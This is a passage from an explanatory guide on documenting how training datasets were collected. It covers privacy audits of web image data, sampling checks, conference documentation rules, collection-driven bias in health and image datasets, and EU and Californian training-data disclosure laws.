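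Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. That was too many to inspect by eye, so they used software to read the text in the images and searched it for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". This produced 3,634 images they could download. They removed illegible and obviously fake documents, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and counted a résumé only if a public profile or news item shared the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or graduation year. Scaling up from the 168 that passed gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés in the full dataset, with 95% confidence.

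They also found images of credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates. To test the face blurring, they ran a second face detector over 100,000 random images and checked by hand the ones where the original software had found no face. The original software had missed human faces in 854 of the 100,000 images, which implies that it missed faces in 100 to 119 million images across CommonPool. Most of the missed faces were tiny, but some were clear enough to recognise.

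These estimates are minimums because the text searches worked mainly in English, many people have no public profile, and the second face detector misses faces too. Dead links make the sample somewhat different from what earlier users downloaded.

A reviewer might look at 300 random images in an afternoon. If a share *p* of all items has some problem, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the faces that the blurring missed, *p* is about 0.85%, so 300 images would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. For the résumés, *p* is about 1 in 76,000, and the chance is only 0.4%.

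The formula also gives a rule of thumb that if a random sample of *n* items contains no problems, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If a random sample of 100 consent forms contains no errors, for example, the error rate is probably below 3%. Other forms may still be invalid, and in a dataset of a million people, 3% would be 30,000.

For rare but serious problems, a targeted search is better than looking at random items. A single hit shows that the problem exists, and if the search covers a random subset, as it did for CommonPool, the hits also give a minimum rate. A reviewer who finds personal documents should keep them out of the published review. Hong and colleagues stored theirs on a secure server and changed details in their examples so that nobody could find the originals.

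### How often records fall short

Recent dataset papers leave out about a third of what a standard record should contain. The papers that Arda and colleagues examined gave an average of 19.2 of the 30 facts on their list. In the 102 papers that people checked by hand, 11.9% of the basic entries, such as name and licence, were missing, compared with 35.6% of the "responsible AI" entries, which include most facts about collection.

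The study favoured datasets with many downloads, so the typical dataset is probably worse documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed all 7,433 dataset cards (the descriptions on dataset pages) then on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% of cards had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% among datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or users may press the makers of popular datasets for details. Either way, a reviewer should expect to do more work on an obscure dataset.

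Reused data is often harder to trace than data gathered directly. Wu and colleagues reviewed every dataset paper from the NeurIPS datasets track in 2021 and 2022, and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. Of these 238 papers, 136 (57%) used existing data, and it was often unclear how the original collectors or the dataset's creators had selected and processed it. The 72 papers based on data gathered directly from people or places generally described the equipment and procedure in detail.

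The same review found that only 40% of the papers discussed ethics, and the reviewers could find no licence for 36 papers. Of 41 papers that relied on crowdworkers, 13 did not name the platform, so readers could not look into the workers' conditions.

Most of these audits measured whether a fact was recorded, without checking that it was correct. Mahari and colleagues' comparison of licences and Sony's check of the forms for FHIBE both showed how common incorrect entries can be, so even a complete record needs the comparison and sampling steps.

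### NeurIPS as a test of compulsory fields

NeurIPS has tightened its requirements several times, which gives some evidence on whether rules improve records. In 2021 it introduced a checklist that explicitly asked authors about payment and ethics board review. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) compares papers that used crowdsourcing before and after the change:

| Disclosed in the paper | 2020 (34 papers) | 2021 (48 papers) |
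|---|---|---|
| Payment | 12% | 54% |
| Ethics board review | 18% | 19% |
| Consent | 9% | 17% |
| Workers' demographics | 12% | 10% |

Asking about payment seems to have worked, but asking about ethics review did not, perhaps because many of the projects never had a review. The increase for consent, from three papers to eight, could easily be chance.

A venue's expectations also seem to matter. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) reports that 65% of 232 papers from the NeurIPS track discussed the limits of generalising from their data, compared with 8% of papers in scientific data journals. However, machine-learning researchers may simply think about generalisation more often than people who publish weather or soil measurements.

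In 2025 NeurIPS made a Croissant file compulsory for datasets but left the responsible-AI fields optional. NeurIPS later reported that hardly anyone used them. The licence is a basic field, yet 11.9% of papers lacked one, mainly in the first round of submissions. Of the track's 2,680 reviewers, 155 answered a survey, and 11% of those had relied on the paper without inspecting the data at all. The true share may well be higher, because reviewers who answer surveys are probably more conscientious than average.

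For 2026, Vanschoren and colleagues made a minimal set of responsible-AI fields compulsory. The form covers:

- the dataset's limits and biases
- personal and sensitive information
- the uses that someone has validated, and the likely social impact
- whether any of the data is synthetic
- the source datasets
- each activity, such as collection or filtering, and the people or software that performed it

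The last entry is the most valuable for a collection record because it links a named agent to a particular piece of work. Consent still has no field of its own, so authors have to mention it under the legal and ethical basis for sensitive information or in the description of an activity, and they can easily forget to.

The penalties also differ. NeurIPS may reject a submission without review if its Croissant file is invalid or its data is inaccessible, but missing responsible-AI fields only lead to a flag during review. NeurIPS does not appear to have published compliance figures for 2026 yet. The share of authors who filled in the fields will probably be high because the rule requires it, so a better measure would be how many activity entries name a specific agent and method. An entry such as "Data collection, performed by the authors" would satisfy the form without doing either.

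*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticises conference policies for still emphasising descriptions of data over measurements of its quality. Sampling could provide some of those measurements. If reviewers asked authors to trace 30 random items and report the result, the record would include at least one tested claim.

### Why records stay poor

The people who write a record get little benefit from it. Writing it takes time just before a deadline, and the record mostly helps strangers who use the data later. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study found it hard to write for these readers.

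Better tools have not solved this. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 publications on dataset documentation, identifies four recurring weaknesses: the tools' designers are unclear about the value of documentation, pay little attention to the settings where people will use the tools, don't address the labour involved, and put off integrating the tools with existing systems. It recommends solutions for institutions rather than individuals. In practice, an employer could set aside paid hours for the record, or refuse to release a dataset until a named person has signed it off.

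Some organisations also stay vague because they fear lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues suggest that authorities consider legal protection for organisations that give regulators and the public the necessary information. This would remove one reason to be vague, but it could be unfair to rights holders if it also protected a company from claims over the data itself. Protection only from penalties for the disclosure would be easier to defend.

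Unclear fields cause errors even when people try hard. Arda and colleagues' trained annotators disagreed about what "publisher" means. Some took it to be the site that hosts the dataset, others the conference or journal, and others the authors' institution. Their agreement score was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. A reviewer should find out which of these a name in that field refers to.

### What automatic tools can recover

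Hugging Face gained more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025, according to figures cited by Arda and colleagues, which is too many for people to document or check by hand. Software can do part of the work well. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads a folder of data and writes a Croissant file. It runs on the publisher's own computer, so a hospital can use it without uploading patient records to a hosting site.

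The program lists every file, calculates a checksum for each, works out which files belong together, and infers whether a column contains whole numbers, text or dates. The developers tested it on 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025. It produced a valid file for 24 of them, and its data types matched those in the authors' own files for 97.9% of the 235 fields that appeared in both.

The program can also recover a few facts about the instrument from file headers, which often give the sampling rate of a heart recording or the type of a medical scan. But the user has to supply the description, creator and licence, because the program can't safely infer them from the files. Al Attrach and colleagues add that Croissant doesn't describe how the data was collected, and that publishers still need a datasheet for that.

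For the same reason, the program cannot verify consent. It can detect that Larkfield's clip table has a "consent" column containing text, but not whether the speakers signed anything. It also cannot determine from an audio file whether Calder made the recording or bought it from someone else.

Language models can fill in more fields by reading the dataset's paper. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems on this task, and the best scored 0.71 out of 1. People who checked the drafts used to build the test marked incomplete answers most often (43% of the problems), followed by information in the wrong field (19.5%). Invented facts made up 9.7%. Someone checking such a draft should therefore spend more time looking for omissions than for invented facts.

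Newer models will probably score higher, but they can't extract a refusal rate or a consent form that the paper never mentions. They can also hide the gap by filling the consent field with a fluent paragraph about "appropriate ethical standards", which a reviewer may be less likely to question than an empty field. Publishers who use a model to draft the record should tell it to leave a field blank when the paper doesn't give the answer, then ask whoever ran the collection to fill in the blanks.

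## Judging bias from how the data was collected

A dataset is *biased* if it differs systematically from the people or situations a model will be used on. The entries in a record let a reader form a specific suspicion of bias and choose a test for it. For example, a reader who knows that Larkfield advertised in newspapers could predict that a recogniser trained on its clips probably makes more errors on speakers under 25. Anyone with recordings from people of different ages could test this, whereas "the speakers may not be representative" is too vague to test. The test is still needed, because confirming every entry in the record doesn't show whether the dataset is biased.

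Four questions lead to most suspicions of this kind. The examples come from the invented StopCheck and Larkfield Voices datasets.

| Question | Entry in the record | Suspicion | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom could the collector reach? | Larkfield recruited through advertisements in two newspapers | A recogniser makes more errors on young speakers | Compare error rates by age |
| Who agreed? | 702 of 1,240 passengers refused the StopCheck survey | Nervous passengers refused more often, so the stops seem safer than they feel | Offer people who refuse a single question instead, and compare the answers |
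| What does the instrument measure badly? | Two iPhone 14 phones, 07:00 to 17:00 | A damage detector fails at night | Photograph 50 of the same stops after dark |
| What did someone pay or instruct the collector to find? | Larkfield's software kept only podcast passages with one speaker | A recogniser fails when people interrupt each other | Test it on conversations |

### Whom the collector could reach

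UK Biobank is a health database of about half a million volunteers. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, most of which were in urban areas. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) includes a map showing that the invitations missed large parts of Great Britain. Reminders would not have solved this problem, because the people missing from the data were never invited. A model trained on the data may therefore do worse for rural patients, which a reader can check by testing the model on records from a rural clinic.

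A low enrolment figure can hide the same problem. Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, studied a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that links patients' genetic data to their medical records. Only 6.6% of about 1.57 million patients had joined, but 64% of those who received an offer accepted it, so the biobank had probably asked only about one patient in ten. Recruiters started with patients who came for operations or blood tests, and later sent messages through the online patient portal. That may be why 70.2% of members received primary care at UCLA, compared with 21.8% of other patients. The researchers had no data on which patients had received an offer, so they could not separate the effect of asking only some patients from that of others refusing. If the record includes the numbers of people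 asked and enrolled, a publisher can at least decide whether to ask more people or to ask them differently.

Web images have a geographical skew for a similar reason. A crawler can collect only photographs that people have posted, so places where few people post them will be underrepresented, even in a collection of billions. The record rarely shows how large the skew is, because web addresses are a poor guide to where an image came from, as with CommonPool's résumés. A reviewer could take a few hundred random images, work out the country from signs, captions and location data, and then compare the model's error rate across regions. NeurIPS expects the makers of a drone-image dataset from Germany and the United States to warn that performance will degrade in other regions. That is a reasonable suspicion, but confirming it requires pictures from those regions.

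### Who agreed

People who agree to share their data often differ from people who don't, and it is hard to guess in which direction. Geneva's university hospital asked recently hospitalised patients by letter to let researchers use their records. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, report that 10,299 of 44,819 patients (23%) signed, 2,761 refused and 28,676 did not reply. The remaining letters never reached the patients.

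Signers had a median age of 54, about ten years higher than that of patients who did not reply. Of the signers, 64% were Swiss and 7.6% had cancer, compared with 48% and 4.2% of those who did not reply. Estimating the cancer rate from signers alone would therefore give 7.6%, while the rate in the two groups together was 5.1%. Dementia and drug abuse were rarer among signers.

The consent procedure may partly explain the skew. The hospital initially sent the form in French and did not follow up, and French speakers were more likely to sign. If the consent entry gave the language of the form and the number of reminders, a reader could suspect this skew from the entry alone. The hospital's data protection policy prevented the researchers from examining patients who had actively refused, so the comparison leaves out the people with the strongest objections.

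UK Biobank, by contrast, was skewed toward healthier people. Only 5.5% of the people it invited joined. Among members, 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in census data for the same population, even though members were older on average. Patients with a serious illness may feel they have more reason to support hospital research, whereas UK Biobank's volunteers had to be well enough to take part. The skew even reversed the relationship between age and poor health. In the census, people born before 1950 were more likely than younger people to report poor health, but in UK Biobank they were slightly less likely to.

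Sex can affect who consents as much as health does. *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system* reports that 4.0% of 231,099 people contacted in four states agreed to take part. Women made up 71.4% of those who agreed and 54.4% of those who did not. But a low consent rate does not always produce a measurable skew. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* reviews 15 studies of health records. In three of the studies that required people to opt in, those who consented did not differ significantly from the rest in age, sex or income.

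### Consent against representativeness

Asking for consent protects people, but people less willing to give it are missing from the data, and a model trained on that data may work badly for them. Publishers can respond to this problem while still asking for consent.

One response is to recruit more people from groups that are likely to be missing. Sony's FHIBE shows that a dataset built on consent need not be mostly Western. But recruiters can balance only the traits they measure. All of Us, an American health research programme, set out to recruit a large and diverse group. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* points out that its members are still volunteers, who may differ from other Americans in their health.

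Weighting adjusts the analysis rather than the recruitment. It gives each person a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is their chance of joining the study. If 2% of invited smokers join and 8% of invited non-smokers do, each smoker counts four times as much as each non-smoker.

Van Alten and colleagues estimated *p* for UK Biobank's members from facts that the census also records, including age, education, health and home ownership. On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias in relationships between traits, such as employment and poor health. That figure somewhat overstates how well the weights work, because the same traits helped set them. When the researchers left the two traits under study out of the calculation, the weights still removed about 69% of the bias, which is a better guide to traits the census doesn't cover.

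Weighting can change results enough to matter for health advice. Before weighting, people who did no exercise had 1.34 times the death rate of people who exercised for more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, the ratio was 2.03. At UCLA, weighting let Pimplaskar and colleagues reproduce 54% more of the known links between genes and diseases.

Weighting reduces precision, however. After weighting, UK Biobank's half a million members provided about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000. Weights also can't represent people who were never invited, so the UK Biobank weights match its members to the invited population, not the whole country.

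Van Alten and colleagues advise new biobanks to collect some of the same facts as a census, because users can calculate weights only from facts that both sources contain. A publisher of voice recordings could easily do this by asking speakers for their age, education and region using the census's wording.

Bosmani and colleagues suggest exploring an opt-out system, under close ethical oversight, in which a hospital uses each patient's data unless they object. This would include most of the Geneva patients who never replied, but the record should not list them as having consented.

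### What the instrument measures badly

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light of two wavelengths through a finger. Testing a sample of arterial blood is more accurate. At the University of Michigan Hospital from January to July 2020, when oximeters gave apparently acceptable readings of 92 to 96%, blood samples showed dangerously low oxygen for 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of such studies, concludes that oximeters probably miss more cases of low oxygen in Black patients, but that there is too little evidence to say firmly how this affects their care.

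*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models that England's health service had supplied for home use by people with covid-19. The study compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with blood samples, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of using ethnicity as a stand-in. For the same true oxygen level, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

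That small shift moved many patients' readings across the threshold at which the official guidance told them to seek help. When the true level was 92% or lower, the oximeter still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings on dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin, depending on the model. Because models differ this much, "pulse oximeter" is too vague a description of the instrument. Readers would not learn of the bias from the manufacturer's accuracy figure either, because the standard measure of total error barely reflects differences in skin tone.

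Studies differ on whether skin tone affects accuracy. Martin and colleagues mention a study of 400 hospital patients in which it did not, although its researchers judged skin tone subjectively. In *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures*, Tekwe, Oladuti and colleagues (2026) found, in a separate dataset, missed cases in 18.9% of observations from people with dark skin and 6.6% from people with light skin.

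The error also affects models trained on the readings. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that models predicted patients' ethnicity better from vital signs that included oximeter readings than from those that included arterial ones. The models scored 0.72 and 0.60 respectively on *AUC*, a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Subtracting the average error for each racial group does not remove the difference in missed cases, according to *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), because the readings differ between groups in more than their average. To see what a correction achieves, a developer needs oximeter readings paired with measurements from blood samples. *BOLD* describes a dataset of 49,099 such pairs from American intensive-care units, with at most five minutes between the reading and the sample.

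### Correcting an error rate for two phones

If the record identifies the instrument, users can also adjust a published error rate to their own circumstances. Suppose a speech recogniser makes errors on 5% of clips from phone A and 20% of clips from phone B. In the test set, 90% of the clips come from phone A, so the overall error rate is:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

A company whose users are split evenly between the two phones should expect:

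0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

That is nearly double the published rate, though the recogniser is the same. The correction requires a separate error rate for each phone, which can be calculated only if someone knows which phone recorded each clip. If the record lists only "various smartphones", nobody can make the correction, and the company will plan for 6.5%.

The gap between the phones may come from differences between their owners. If phone B is cheaper, its owners may live in noisier homes or have accents that are rare in the training data. To find out, the publisher could record the same people on both phones.

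Tekwe and colleagues made this kind of comparison for glucose sensors, using data from 45 people who had worn two brands at the same time. They counted how many people spent more than 4% of the time below a common threshold for low blood sugar, and found 17 using one brand's readings and none using the other's. Because the people were the same, the difference must have come from the sensors or how they were worn. A record that listed only "glucose sensor" would have hidden the difference.

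### When a model recognises the hospital

A model can also learn to recognise where its data came from and use that as a shortcut to the diagnosis, as happened with the metal tokens in hospital X-rays.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from these two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the X-rays from the two institutions only by where they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate model identified the institution for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources.

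The researchers then built artificial training sets to check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. When pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, the model did about as well in Indiana as on test images from those institutions. When the rates differed tenfold, its score improved at the original institutions but not in Indiana.

A reader who knows how many images and cases came from each hospital can first calculate, without running the model, how well the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis. If it predicts the diagnosis well, a high overall score is weak evidence that the model recognizes the disease, and the developer should test the model on images from a hospital that contributed no training data.

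*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports the same weakness. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model that could tell four public X-ray datasets apart almost perfectly. They also trained seven kinds of diagnostic model on each dataset and tested them on the others. One diagnostic model trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital had an AUC of 0.872 on other patients there, 0.860 on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, and 0.498 on X-rays from Stanford, which is no better than guessing. From the records, most people would have expected Stanford to be the closer match, since both it and the Boston hospital are in the United States and the makers of their datasets used the same labelling software.

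Larger models can have the same problem. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models that developers can use to build diagnostic tools. Agreement between two models about which chest X-rays were alike depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings.

Collecting from a single region is not a reliable fix either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained on X-rays from one region still did much worse on outside data, and calls for routine reporting of the hospital system and image processing. Rafferty and Rajan note that most public datasets do not document scanner settings or processing. Researchers sometimes infer the source from other metadata, but *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn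 in Radiology?* (2026) cautions against treating such proxies as true hospital labels. A column with the hospital's name or code would be better.

### What the collector had reason to find

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to write sampling instructions that skew a dataset. To test oximeters, Martin and colleagues deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would have contained. As a result, only 31% of the patients with a recorded ethnicity were white, well below the share in the British population. This was sensible for the test, but anyone who used the data to describe England's intensive-care patients would be badly wrong.

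The same applies to DICES, the chatbot dataset in MLCommons' example, where people were told to provoke unsafe answers. If a third of the answers were unsafe, a developer could not conclude that ordinary users would see a similar rate. To measure the rate ordinary users see, the developer would need a random sample of their conversations.

Payment can have less obvious effects. Suppose a council pays two euros for each picture of a damaged bus shelter. A collector has a reason to photograph one cracked pane from four angles and to skip intact shelters. Counting the distinct stops in the data would reveal the repetition, and sending someone else to 30 random stops would show whether the collector had skipped the intact ones. Sony found with FHIBE that fair pay doesn't remove such incentives.

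### What only tests on the data can show

A record contains only what somebody thought to write down. Zech and colleagues knew which institution each X-ray came from, but they could not fully establish how else the institutions differed. A reader also can't tell from the record how large an effect is, or whether a particular model is sensitive to it. For example, two recognisers trained on the same clips may differ greatly in their accuracy on recordings from phone B.

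Tests have limits too, especially for small groups. If a recogniser makes errors on 4 of 20 clips from one group, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare single figures with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests suited to each group's size and a calculation of the smallest gap that a sample of that size could reveal. A reviewer with 20 clips should therefore report that the test was too small and ask for more recordings before concluding that the recogniser works equally well for that group.

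### Whether users act on the record

The evidence on whether collection records change people's choices is mostly indirect and not very encouraging. Companies trained commercial image generators on LAION-5B against its makers' advice, and the practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study cared more about having approval to use a dataset than about whether they should use it. Full documentation is linked to downloads on Hugging Face, but either could be causing the other.

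The history of pulse oximeters also suggests that publishing a problem may not be enough to fix it. According to *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, researchers have observed the racial difference since at least 1990. The current international standard still requires readings from only ten people and has no requirements on skin tone, though a revision is under way. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance that recommends testing on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. The guidance would still allow a difference of 1.5 percentage points, which is about the largest that Martin and colleagues measured.

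A direct test would offer two groups of developers the same choice of datasets, give collection records to only one group, and compare which datasets each group chose and which checks it ran. In the meantime, publishers can make important differences easier to notice. Larkfield, for example, could run a widely used recogniser on its clips and list the error rate for each phone model on the download page, so that a developer in a hurry would see the gap without already suspecting it.

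## Judging legal and ethical compliance from the record

Using a dataset can lead to legal action even if the data suits the model. Europe and California now require many AI developers to document or disclose where their training data came from, but none of the main disclosure laws requires them to state whether the people in the data consented.

These laws apply to the party that offers a model or system, which the EU's AI Act calls the *provider*, not to the party that published the dataset. A provider that used someone else's data therefore depends on the publisher's record for many of its answers.

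| Law | Who must comply | Method | Consent of individuals | Collector and source | Published or on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | How they obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data | **Not required.** Original purpose of collecting personal data | Origin and provenance | On file for authorities |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | How they obtained and selected the data | **Not required** | Type and provenance of data | On file for the EU's AI Office |
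| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models | Crawlers, their behaviour and collection dates | **Not required.** Measures to respect rights holders' opt-outs | Large public datasets and main web domains; few private suppliers | Published |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Collection dates, processing and use of synthetic data | **Not required.** Whether the data includes personal information | Sources or owners; whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Published |

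The gap in the consent column is partly deliberate, because the GDPR already requires controllers to notify people of the legal basis for using their data. The European Commission says the public summary does not replace those notices. This works for people who receive the notices, but a company choosing a dataset doesn't receive them and has to get the facts about consent from the collection record.

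### High-risk systems in Europe

The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if companies or authorities use them for purposes such as recruitment, education or border control. Under Article 10, the provider's data governance must cover how it collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

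Annex IV sets out the contents of the technical file and calls the part about training data "datasheets". The provider must describe each dataset's provenance and main characteristics, and how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. Authorities can demand to see it, but the public has no right to.

Of the details Article 10 covers, the original purpose of collection is the closest to a record of consent. Suppose a provider uses old hospital scans to train a system that sorts emergency patients. If the provider records the original purpose as "treatment of the patients scanned", a regulator can see that the purpose has changed and ask what legal basis covers the new one. The purpose alone doesn't show whether any patient agreed.

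These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Publishers should still record the purpose of a dataset now, because a dataset published today could easily end up in a system that goes on sale in 2028, when the person who knows why the data was collected may have changed jobs.

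The amendment also extends the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use data such as ethnicity for this purpose if no other data would do and they deleted it afterwards. It also barred them from passing the data to others, so a record should mark any columns collected only for bias testing.

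### The public summary for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. The duty also covers free and open-source models. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 and may leave gaps in the summary if they state and justify them. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

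A provider has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for a given medium, such as text or images. A company that trained on forty public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would make up 2.5%. A provider has to name private datasets from vendors only if their use is publicly known. For data from its own users, the provider states which of its services the data came from, but not whether those users agreed or merely failed to opt out.

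Suppose a provider trained a model on Larkfield Voices, the invented dataset with three levels of consent. If the dataset fell below the 3% threshold, the summary might only need to describe it as "public speech recordings in English". A speaker from Calder Audio's recordings could not tell from that entry that the provider had used their voice to train the model.

The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the summary form correctly, but it does not check individual works. The Commission says collecting data lawfully remains the provider's responsibility under other laws. A compliant summary is therefore weak evidence that the provider had the right to use the data.

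Annex XI requires a fuller technical file, which the AI Office can request. Many open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022, including free ones. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 3111* (Public.Law) has required developers to post documentation on their websites before making such a system, or a substantial update to one, available to Californians.

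*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the twelve topics the law lists. Besides the facts in the table, developers must state the number and types of data points, how the data serves the system's purpose, whether copyright or other intellectual property rights protect any of it, and when they first used it. The law sets no penalty of its own, and enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law.

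xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the requirements are too vague, and that they would make it give up trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

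A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, so the law still applies.

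The Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's arguments, if they succeed on appeal, could have consequences beyond California, threatening other AI transparency laws and even common disclosure rules in finance. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief supporting disclosure. On its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

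California says the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the state's law does not require developers to report on bias. A more general summary poses less risk to trade secrets but is less useful for spotting bias or comparing products.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in under 300 words. It lists the sources as public data, data accessed through partnerships, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It mentions that users can opt out of training, but not whether anyone opted in. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings that make it easier to compare with the law, but its "Sources and Owners of Datasets" section also lists kinds of dataset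 rather than naming them. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, expects other developers to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make vague disclosures the norm.

The European form is more demanding, so the entries in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) are more specific in places.

| What the Commission asks for | OpenAI's entry | What a reader still lacks |
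|---|---|---|
| Names of crawlers | GPTBot | Any crawler used before GPTBot |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | What the first date refers to |
| List of the main domains crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources | The name of any domain |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Which of its snapshots |
| Licensing deals with rights holders, yes or no | "Other", with a description of partnerships | A yes or no |
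| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models | The names of the rest |

The crawling date of March 2013 is puzzling because OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. In its California disclosure, the company says it began collecting data in about 2018. The 2013 date may be when the oldest pages appeared online, or when another organisation first saved them. In either case, it would describe the material or an earlier collector, but was entered as a fact about OpenAI's own collection.

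OpenAI is fairly typical. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these public summaries of training content on 242 criteria, such as whether an entry is clear and complete and whether a rights holder could act on it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method.

The AI Accountability Lab had found only five public summaries by 12 January 2026, but it had 39 by early August. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Mistral had not named its crawler, which makes the crawler hard for websites to block. Anthropic had written that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. OpenAI uses the same wording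 for GPT-6 Astra.

A later count, in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one. The growth suggests that the start of enforcement persuaded companies to publish something. The grades are less encouraging:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus v1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
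| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Midjourney image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

The grades reflect the researchers' reading of the Act, not a regulator's findings, and outsiders can't check most entries against the training data. Still, the best grades went to small or publicly minded developers, which shows that developers can fill in the form well. These developers may also find it easier, since a company that trains on a few open datasets has less to list and less to fear from rights holders.

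The word "consent" can mislead even in a well-graded summary. In its summary for Apertus v1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) says it filtered the data to respect "consent by website owners", including opt-outs added after the original crawl. Applying later opt-outs is good practice, and few others do it, but a website owner cannot consent for the people described on the site.

### When the manner of acquisition decides the case

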